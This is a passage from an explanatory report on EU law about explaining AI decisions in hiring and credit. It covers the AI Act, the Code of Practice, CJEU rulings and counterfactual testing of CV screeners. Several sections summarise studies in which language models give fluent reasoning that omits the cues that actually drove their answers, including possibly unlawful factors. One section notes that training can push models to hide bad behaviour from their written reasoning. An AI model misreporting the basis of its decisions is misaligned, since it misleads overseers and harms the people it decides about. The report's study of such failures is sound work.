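- the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable uses and the kinds of system it can go into;
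- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer curated them.

None of this describes how the model arrives at an output. Annex XI, which lists what the developer must document for authorities under Article 53(1)(a), goes further into the model's design, but authorities see it only if they ask. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which covers both duties, marks who is to receive each item:

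| Information about the model | Authorities, on request | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Exact for the AI Office, a range for national authorities | A range |
| Origin of the data and curation methods | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | No |
| Key design choices in training, and the reasons | Yes | No |
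| What the model is designed to optimise for | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect biases in the training data | Yes | No |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The last row matters most for hiring, because a firm that must check its own product for discrimination has no right under the form to know how the developer checked the model for it. Even the authorities may not learn much, because the recommended length for that entry is 200 words.

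The form is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025. Developers that don't sign the Code have to show by other means that they comply. The Code's *Transparency Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, also commits signatories to giving downstream firms the additional information they need to comply with the Act. Signatories have 14 days to provide it, except in exceptional circumstances.

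This commitment is more useful to the firm than the form, because the firm can ask about its own use of the model. Trade secrets limit this commitment too. A developer could plausibly cite them to withhold raw reasoning text, but it would struggle to justify refusing to say whether the text the firm receives is a summary. The firm should ask in writing and keep the reply, since a refusal helps explain gaps in the firm's technical documentation.

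### The written agreement under Article 25(4)

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model for it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other assistance that will enable the provider "to fully comply" with the Act. The agreement could cover access to the model as well as documents about it. Like the documentation duty, this requirement applies to CV-screening tools from 2 December 2027.

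It is unclear whether Article 25(4) has an exception for trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects them, but it mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3. The reference to paragraph 3 looks like a drafting error, because that paragraph determines when a product manufacturer counts as a provider and doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. The firm could argue from the wording that paragraph 4 has no exception. The developer would cite recital 88, under which suppliers should assist without compromising their trade secrets. Recitals aren't binding, but a court is unlikely to read paragraph 4 as removing trade secret protection between business partners.

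Bargaining power is a bigger obstacle for most firms. The Act doesn't fix the contents of the agreement, and a small firm that buys from one of the largest developers will usually be offered standard terms. The AI Office may recommend model terms, which would be voluntary. A firm that can negotiate should ask for:

- a fixed version of the model, with notice before the developer changes or withdraws it;
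- the raw reasoning text, or at least a statement of how the developer shortens it;
- any results the developer has from testing the model on hiring decisions;
- permission to run large numbers of altered CVs through the model;
- prompt notice of newly discovered faults.

### What the Code of Practice provides on reasoning and access

Article 55 adds duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable models, whose failures could harm the public on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not require them to explain particular outputs to their customers.

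The Code has a chapter on these duties too. Its chairs wrote it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains several passages on explanation and reasoning text:

- Appendix 1.3.3 lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of systemic risk.
- Measure 3.5 gives "hidden chains-of-thought" as an example of what developers can monitor because third parties can't see it. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.
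- The same measure commits developers to giving independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to their most capable models, and to the chains of thought "if available". Models that are similarly safe to an already assessed one are exempt.
- Measure 5.1 suggests filtering out training data that could lead to "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces".
- Appendix 3.4 gives evaluation teams access, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients and chains of thought.
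- The glossary mentions reasoning traces that represent a model's "inner workings" as one way to show that an evaluation is sound.

Most of these passages are examples, or depend on what is appropriate or available. The access is for evaluating systemic risk, so a firm that wants to explain why its tool rejected a candidate can't claim that access. But the passages show that the experts who drafted the Code, and the developers who signed it, regard unfaithful reasoning text as a problem, which is relevant to a firm thinking of relying on such text.

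### Experiments on written reasoning

The tool already produces a paragraph of reasons for each candidate, and the easiest option would be to pass it on. The paragraph counts as an explanation because it answers a question, but it is more output from the same model and may not accurately reflect how the model reached its result.

Reasons that a model writes after its decision are especially weak evidence of how it decided. The model receives the CV and the decision as input and produces text that fits both. The firm can test this by telling the model that it recommended the opposite and asking why. If the reasons are just as fluent, their fluency doesn't indicate that they are accurate. A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful because the model writes it before the answer, and the answer can depend on it.

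In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested chains of thought by adding irrelevant cues to multiple-choice questions. In some prompts a user suggested an answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was "(A)". The cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cues.

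Those models had no special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, applied the same idea to models that had. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint. When the hint led the model to switch to the answer it suggested, they checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the hints a developer would most want to know about, such as answers from a source the model was not supposed to have, the figures were 20% and 29%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length was not a sign of honesty.

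These percentages are for two models from early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) finds that faithfulness depends on where a cue appears and how the model receives it, so a single percentage may not be enough. For example, a rate measured with hints in exam questions may be a poor guide to how a model treats a remark in a CV.

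*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises another follow-up, in which Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a second language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. So the model's internal activity contained evidence that the text lacked or obscured, as with the calculation in the previous section that Claude Opus 4.6 completed before its tool ran.

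*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a serious objection to all the hint experiments, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short account leaves something out, and the considerations it includes may still have contributed to the answer. A recruiter who writes "no driving licence" has given a true reason even if the candidate's handwriting also annoyed her. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses written reasoning as worthless, but it doesn't help the firm much, because the omitted factor may be the unlawful one.

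The firm can therefore use the model's paragraph as a draft and check it, and part of that check needs no access to the model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems built on language models, examines whether the stated reasons are consistent with the CV. If the paragraph states that a candidate has no management experience but her CV lists three years of it, the explanation is wrong regardless of how the model produced its decision. The audit doesn't treat consistency as proof that the reasons match the model's internal computation. The instructions for use should explain this limit, or recruiters will read the paragraph as a record of how the model decided.

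### Why developers hide or summarise the reasoning

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, and gave users a summary. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), cited competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble.

The commercial reason is the easiest to understand. A chain of thought shows how to solve a problem step by step, so it is excellent training material for a rival that wants to copy the model through its outputs.

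One argument for hiding a model's raw reasoning is that this helps the developer monitor the model. If customers could read the reasoning, the developer would feel pressure to train the model to write only polite and acceptable text. The model might then continue its bad behaviour without revealing it in the reasoning. OpenAI wanted to avoid training the reasoning in this way, so it did not want to show it to users. Raw reasoning can also contain dangerous details that the final answer leaves out, or help people find ways around a model's safeguards.

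The developer's reasons have some merit, but withholding the raw text leaves the firm worse off. The raw reasoning may already omit a reason, and a summary written by another model can omit more. If a summary doesn't mention the candidate's age, the firm can't tell whether the original reasoning mentioned it. The developer could address most of its concerns by releasing the raw text only to vetted business customers under a duty of confidentiality, and Article 25(4) gives the two sides an occasion to agree on this.

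### Changing one fact in the CV

The firm can find out whether a fact affects the recommendation by changing that fact in the CV and running the tool again, as the lender did with the loan application. It doesn't need the reasoning text for this. But a language model can give different answers to the same input, which complicates the test.

Suppose the tool rejects a candidate for a project manager's job. She lacks the certificate the advert asks for, and her CV mentions 12 months of parental leave. The firm runs four versions of the CV through the tool 100 times each. The numbers are invented.

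| Version of the CV | "Invite", out of 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 42 |
| Original, with one unrelated sentence reworded | 44 |
| "Parental leave" changed to "sabbatical" | 58 |
| Certificate added | 93 |

The certificate makes by far the largest difference. But the word "parental" appears to cost her 16 percentage points, although the length of the break is the same. The standard error of that difference is:

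√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 0.07

This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 30 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. With ten runs of each version, a result of 4 against 6 could easily have been due to chance.

Suppose that the model's paragraph cited the missing certificate in 55 of the 58 rejections of the original CV, and the parental leave in two. The paragraph gave the main reason correctly but almost always omitted the one that could be unlawful, so a firm that read only the stated reasons would have noticed nothing wrong.

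A second test shows whether the problem extends beyond one candidate. The firm takes 500 CVs that mention a career break and runs each once with "parental leave" and once with "sabbatical". In 440 cases the recommendation is the same. In 42 the tool rejects only the parental version, and in 18 only the sabbatical version. If these differences were random, the 60 cases should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur about 3 times in 1,000. Overall, the tool rejects 24 more CVs with "parental leave" than with "sabbatical", a difference of 4.8 percentage points.

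*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this kind of search and tests it on hiring decisions, using 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. It reports a concept as an unmentioned bias only if the effect is statistically significant after a correction for the number of concepts tested, and the model mentions the concept in no more than 30% of its responses to the pairs where the decision changed. Without the correction, if the firm tests 20 facts at the usual 5% level, it should expect one false alarm. A simple correction would divide 5% by 20, and the 16-point difference for the single candidate would then need about 175 runs of each version to be significant.

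Changing one attribute of a text without altering others is harder than changing a number in a table. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested whether screening models prefer candidates who express trust in AI. From 2,484 real CVs, the researchers kept 566 that had a suitable introduction and did not mention AI. A language model then rewrote only the introduction, in a consistently professional tone so that the sceptical versions would not sound more negative. The model also had to identify the phrases that expressed the intended attitude. A firm that uses a language model to alter its CVs needs similar checks, and someone should read a sample of the altered CVs.

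The reworded sentence in the first table controls for the same problem. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that screening models' results change when a CV presents the same competence differently. If an unrelated change of wording had moved the result by 15 points, the firm couldn't have attributed a 16-point change to the parental leave.

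After finding the effect, the firm can remove the stated reason for a career break before the CV reaches the model, then repeat the test. Other parts of the CV might still reveal the reason.

### Repeating the run

The original CV received an invitation in 42 of 100 runs. The system rejected the candidate after a single run, so chance played a large part in the outcome, and an explanation that lists only her qualifications leaves that out. A provider has to know how often this happens and can find out by rerunning a sample of applications.

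Taking the majority of several runs helps only modestly. If a candidate has a 42% chance of an invitation in each run, a majority of nine runs would still favour inviting her about 31% of the time. It would be better to use the tool's output only when repeated runs agree, and to send the other candidates to a recruiter without a recommendation.

Running the same prompt many times can also show what the model tends to consider. In *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small model with published weights, whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They used eight CVs, each under four names that suggested different combinations of sex and race, and collected 500 chains of thought for every combination. They then replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and sorted the sentences about each CV into 32 groups of similar meaning. Researchers can use these groups to compare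 how often the model raises a point, such as a lack of experience, for one name and for another, which a single chain of thought can't show. The method still depends on what the model writes, and a firm that receives only summaries of the chains of thought would be counting the summariser's sentences.

If the developer replaces the model, the firm has to repeat all these tests, and it may no longer be able to reproduce an old decision.

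### Letting a readable rule decide

The firm can also redesign the tool so that the language model doesn't make the recommendation. The model extracts facts from the CV, each with the line it came from, and a scorecard turns the facts into a result:

| Fact | Points | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Each year of project management, up to five | 10 | 40 (four years) |
| Required certificate | 30 | 0 |
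| Fluent in the team's working language | 20 | 20 |
| Total, with 70 needed for an invitation | | 60 |

The explanation of the rule is now exact. The candidate would have passed with the certificate or with one more year of experience, and her parental leave by itself neither helps nor hurts her. How the model reads the CV remains opaque, but anyone can check the result against the CV. If the model found four years of experience and the CV shows five, the candidate can point to the missing year.

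This works only if the model extracts facts that a person can verify. If the firm asks it to rate "leadership potential" from 1 to 10 and puts the rating in the scorecard, the system becomes opaque again, as it did when a language model turned loan descriptions into risk scores. Extraction can also be unfair because the model may recognise familiar job titles more reliably than foreign ones, so the firm should compare error rates between groups of candidates.

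Using a scorecard could in principle lower the quality of the evaluations. A recruiter or a language model might rate an unusual career highly even though no scorecard has a criterion for it. The firm can test whether this flexibility improves hiring before giving up a clear explanation to keep it. The redesigned tool remains high-risk because it still evaluates candidates.

### Keeping logs, especially for agents

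Testing a decision again requires knowing exactly what the model received. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection duties also limit how long an employer may keep CVs.

Logs matter more if the tool is an agent, a system that plans several steps and uses other software to carry them out. It might look up a candidate's portfolio, compare it with the CV and send the rejection itself. An error in an early step can affect later ones, so the final output alone may reveal little about what went wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists missing audit trails among the ways such systems fail, along with stated reasoning that doesn't reflect the actual computation. The European Commission describes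 its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

For the CV tool, a useful log would contain:

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether the firm can repeat the run |
| The instructions and CV text as sent | Whether the CV contained hidden instructions to the model |
| Documents the system retrieved, with their versions | What else the model had read |
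| Every tool call, with its inputs and result | Where a wrong fact entered |
| The full output, marked as raw reasoning or a summary | Which reasons the model stated at the time |
| Who approved or overruled the result, when and why | Whether a person really reviewed it |

The retrieved documents are easy to overlook. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) give the example of a credit advice chatbot whose developer rebuilds its document index. The share of answers with invented facts rises from 4% to 9%, although the model's weights haven't changed. They propose recording a digital fingerprint of the document collection and reassessing the system whenever the fingerprint changes.

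They also sort an agent's actions by how much approval they need. The system waits for a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. It can take reversible steps with moderate risk immediately and queue them for later review, and staff check only a sample of the rest. The CV tool could search a portfolio without approval, but a rejection email should wait, because the employer can't easily invite back a candidate who has since accepted another job.

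Paul and Nandy turn such requirements into 43 automatic checks. In two company deployments, the checks found everything that a manual audit had found, with about 75% less labour. Paul and Nandy leave explaining varying outputs under Article 13 to future work. A log can't explain them either, because it records that the agent opened a portfolio before rejecting the candidate, but not whether the portfolio affected the decision. To find out, the firm can restore the saved inputs, replace the portfolio with a neutral one and repeat the last step many times.

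### Switching to an open-weight model

If the developer won't provide what the firm needs, the firm can use a model with published weights. The firm can then see the whole chain of thought, decide when to change versions, and repeat a run under the same conditions. It can also use gradients, probes and other methods that need the weights.

A firm that builds on an open model instead may get less documentation. Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts developers from having to provide documentation to authorities and downstream firms if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, or downloadable models whose licences restrict use or modification.

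The documentation that open developers publish voluntarily often has little detail on the points that matter here. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites a study that compared 100 model descriptions on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, with the requirements of Annex IV. The descriptions usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability. The paper's own search of more than four million descriptions found few references to the Act, and compliance statements mostly concerned who was responsible, with little on how anyone complied.

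Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components from its written agreement requirement, but expressly not general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires a firm that downloads an open model to have a written agreement with a developer it may never have contacted. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) doesn't remove this requirement, because it doesn't cover high-risk systems. If the firm retrains the model, it may also become the provider of the modified version, although the Code limits its documentation commitments to the modification.

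Open access also doesn't establish whether the model's stated reasons are true. DeepSeek R1's weights are published and anyone can read its full reasoning, yet that reasoning mentioned the hints in Anthropic's experiment only 39% of the time. With an open model, the firm would still have to change the facts in the CV and count the results, but it could investigate further when the results and the stated reasons disagree.

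## Answering a person who asks why they were refused

The refused loan applicant's best-established claim rests on the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the highest authority on what EU law means, ruled on a very similar case. Until then, lawyers had disagreed for nine years about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation.

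### The right-to-explanation debate

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

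Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person who was refused ask the company for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information without being asked. None of these articles uses the word "explanation", which appears only in recital 71. That recital mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions it covers.

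Goodman and Flaxman (2016) started the debate by predicting, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general, which a company can give before it decides anything, from the reasons for a particular decision, and argued that the GDPR guaranteed only the general explanation.

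Those who denied that the GDPR gives a right to an explanation had good textual arguments. Article 22(3) lists the safeguards without mentioning an explanation. Parliament had wanted one in the article, but the final text mentions it only in a recital, and recitals are not binding. Article 15(1)(h) also repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which can require a company to inform people when it collects their data, before there is any decision to explain.

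Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, at a minimum to exercise her rights. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation were so separate, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can often derive the result. That is true of a scorecard but much less true of an opaque model, since a general description of the lender's network would not let anyone work out the 0.34.

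National practice also varied. According to *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, commissioned by an Austrian ministry, Austria's data protection authority expected companies to disclose the input variables and how they weighted them. The country's Federal Administrative Court required them to disclose the principle underlying the calculation, but not the formula.

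### The 10-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. The case began in Austria, when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments.

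CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court decided that this was not enough for her to understand her score.

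The company sent nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already complied. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what compliance would involve. In the expert's opinion, the company had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
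- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The information the company had sent CK, including her score, indicated very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her on the ground that she could not pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to reveal, whether CK had to be able to verify it, and what should happen if the disclosure involved trade secrets or other people's data.

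### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice first compared the language versions of Article 15(1)(h). The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" are closer to "useful", the Romanian word to "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words to "important". The Court treated these senses as complementary and concluded that the article covers all relevant information about how a company uses personal data to reach a result automatically.

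The Court of Justice's argument from purpose is more persuasive. People have the right to this information mainly so that they can give their point of view and contest the decision, and they can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had argued much the same. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, and cited recital 71 in support. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that the recital creates no right by itself, but the Court used it to interpret Article 15(1)(h), which does create one.

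A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy for her to understand and obtain, and the complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from giving it.

The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It also quoted official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. So a lender can't answer the applicant by sending her its formula, and normally doesn't have to disclose it. This helps providers of opaque models, because the duty to explain does not depend on being able to describe every internal step.

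The Court then suggested a more practical approach, writing that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who denied in 2017 that the right existed, proposed this kind of explanation with Russell the same year.

That sentence leaves the decision to the national court, and it concerns whether the information is transparent and intelligible, which is not quite the same as being complete. The preceding paragraph of the judgment requires the explanation to make clear which of the person's data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must also make clear "how they have been used". A lender that sends only one counterfactual is taking a risk, most of which it can avoid by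 also listing the data and describing in a sentence or two how the system uses them.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The Court held that if Dun & Bradstreet reached one result by weighting CK's data equally and the real profiling reached another, the company must explain the difference. Even a clear explanation of some other procedure does not count. A feature attribution that names the wrong factor is therefore legally as well as technically defective.

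CK still has little way to check the explanation she receives. The Court did not adopt the expert's proposal to give her a year of other people's scores. It pointed out that she can inspect her own data under another part of Article 15, but that only helps her find errors in the inputs. She depends on an authority or a court to find out whether the explanation matches the model.

### Information that the company calls secret

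Dun & Bradstreet's main defence had been trade secrecy. The Court of Justice accepted that the right of access has to be balanced against other rights, including trade secrets and the privacy of other people. But a company that considers some of the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the person may see and can't withhold everything.

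An Austrian provision generally denied people a right of access if access would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court's ruling made that provision unlawful, because a member state can't fix in advance the result of a balancing exercise that EU law requires in each case.

The judgment does not make clear whether the company must send the material to an authority as soon as it withholds something, or only once the person complains. The second reading is more practical, since authorities could hardly review every refused loan, but the wording would support the first. A lender can often avoid the question by giving an explanation that reveals very little about the formula, such as telling the applicant that she would have got the loan with no missed payments.

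CK's case also shows how long it can take to get an explanation. She won in the Federal Administrative Court in 2019, but when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, the Vienna court still had to decide what information the company owed her.

### When a score is itself a decision

The right under Article 15(1)(h) is certain to apply only if there is an automated decision within the meaning of Article 22. Credit agencies used to argue that they only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

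*SCHUFA Holding* (2023), case C-634/21, concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract.

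Its reasoning was partly practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would owe her no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. This is also why CK could pursue Dun & Bradstreet instead of the phone operator.

The Court also treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. A company that uses a score to determine its decisions therefore needs one of the three exceptions before it considers how to explain the result.

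The hypothetical lender refuses everyone below 0.50 automatically, so its decisions are solely automated even without relying on *SCHUFA*. The harder case is a lender whose employee reviews and confirms each score. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly", but according to the referring German court, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. That case concerned a score bought from outside, but the same reasoning should apply to a lender's own score if its staff hardly ever depart from it. European data protection authorities had already advised that token human involvement does not count. The best evidence would be the lender's records of how often staff overrule the model, which it needs for human oversight anyway.

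### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 covers decisions in which a person has a real say. The text, available in the European Commission's *Article 86*, sets three conditions:

- the deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way;
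- she considers the effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse.

If a recruiter reads a CV-screening tool's recommendation and then rejects the candidate, the recruiter has acted on the tool's output. The candidate can therefore ask the employer for an explanation, even though the rejection is not an automated decision under the GDPR.

Unusually for a legal test, the last condition depends on the person's own view. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center advises applicants to say in their request how the decision affects them, unless this is obvious. It says there is dispute over whether a purely financial loss is enough. Applicants who suspect discrimination should say so, because discrimination clearly concerns a fundamental right.

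She is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR does not expressly require an explanation of the system's role. For the CV tool, that explanation would include whether a recruiter could depart from the recommendation and whether the recruiter did. According to the manual, an explanation of the main elements should include the main reasons, the data used, the weight of each criterion, roughly how the system works and the consequences for the person. The manual doesn't call for source code, and it acknowledges that probably nobody can explain every parameter of a complex model. Much of this list is the manual's interpretation, since the article says only "main elements".

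If a credit agency runs the model and a phone company uses the score, then according to the manual the agency would probably be the deployer who owes the explanation, by the same logic as in *SCHUFA*. This is plausible, but a court could also hold the phone company responsible, because it uses the score to decide about its customer.

Under Article 86(3), the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, the GDPR provides an explanation of fully automated decisions about people, so Article 86 adds little for those decisions. The manual describes the boundary between the two rights as unclear and recommends assuming that both apply and answering them in one letter. The company then has to write a few extra sentences about the system's role, but it avoids a dispute over which right the person meant.

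Enforcement is weak. The manual notes that the Act provides no direct fine for breaching Article 86, whereas a breach of the GDPR's right of access can bring a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A person can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but Osborne Clarke's markup of the Act shows that the authority only has to take such complaints into account in its supervision, and nothing in Article 85 obliges it to decide her case.

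### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The date Article 86 takes effect is disputed. Under Article 113, the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where that article sets a different date, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus kept this general date. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

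On one reading, people have been able to use Article 86 since August. The article identifies the systems it covers by referring to Annex III, which has not been postponed. The legislature chose which parts to delay, even making an exception for one paragraph of Article 6, so it could easily have delayed Article 86 too. Its reason for the delay, that the standards were late, also doesn't fit the article very well, because a bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell a customer why it refused her.

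The other reading relies on the words "high-risk AI system". Article 6, which is in Section 1, makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. Until Section 1 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 covers none. Article 6(3) also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, and without that provision nobody could tell which systems Article 86 covers.

The European Commission took this second view in *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), slides for national delegates in December 2025. It wrote that provisions such as Article 86 "may already apply" but "do not yet have practical effect" because nobody is subject to them yet. The Commission was discussing its own proposal, which tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead, but it also postpones Section 1, so the same argument applies. The Commission's opinion doesn't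 bind the courts. Its later *Frequently Asked Questions* lists December 2027 as the date for obligations on Annex III systems and August 2026 as the start of enforcement, but doesn't mention Article 86.

The second reading is better, and Article 111(2) supports it. Its exemption for older systems covers every Annex III system used before 2 December 2027, so even if Article 86 has formally applied since August, a deployer sued under it today could rely on the exemption. The two readings lead to nearly the same result until December 2027, so the refused applicant should base her request on other laws.

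### Borrowers and platform workers

One of those laws is the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225. Member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages.

Article 18 applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The lender can't avoid it by having an employee confirm the score. The consumer may ask for:

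- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- an opportunity to give her point of view;
- a review of the assessment and of the decision on the loan.

The lender must tell a rejected applicant without delay that it has refused her, that it used automated processing, and how she can get a human assessment and contest the result.

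The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, gives couriers, drivers and others who work through apps a stronger version of these rights. Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts and reasons. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the necessary laws.

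Both are directives, and a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If her country is late in implementing them, she must rely on the GDPR or existing national law, though courts must interpret national law in line with the directives as far as possible.

The rights differ most in how automated a decision must be and how quickly the company must answer.

| Right | Decisions covered | Time limit |
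|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | One month, or up to three for complex requests |
| Consumer credit, Article 18 | Any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | None in the directive for the explanation |
| Platform work, Article 11 | Any decision that an automated system took or supported | Written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect; two weeks for a review |
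| AI Act, Article 86 | Any significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | None |

The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center suggests applying the GDPR's one-month deadline to requests under Article 86. It also cites studies in which companies often ignored requests for information or answered them inadequately, so a formal deadline may have little effect.

### Pending cases and proposed changes

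The first questions about Article 86 reached the Court of Justice long before the article could apply. In November 2024 a court in Sofia referred a dispute between the phone company Yettel Bulgaria and a customer who had not paid his bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees is a decision under Article 86.

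*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists 17 questions from a Bulgarian court. The court asks whether a consumer may learn which algorithm calculated an invoice and what parameters it used, whether a judge may demand the source code, and whether a human judge must be able to review the result. It also asks whether a consumer can be ordered to pay part of the legal costs if the company explained its calculation only after suing them.

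The customer is unlikely to win under Article 86. Annex III doesn't list phone billing, and software that applies a fixed tariff may not be an AI system at all. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026), Smith thought that neither this case nor a second one, C-245/25, could yet succeed under the article. Both were still undecided when he wrote. Most of the questions in this case rest on consumer law, and the Court could still say something useful about that.

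The Commission's November 2025 proposal to change the GDPR could matter more. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which a company may make decisions by automated means alone. A lender could then rely on the contract exception even if an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would also let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might then refuse a request from someone who wants evidence for a discrimination claim, calling it an abuse.

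The proposal does not rewrite Article 15(1)(h), so the duty to explain would remain. White & Case reported in July 2026 that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating.

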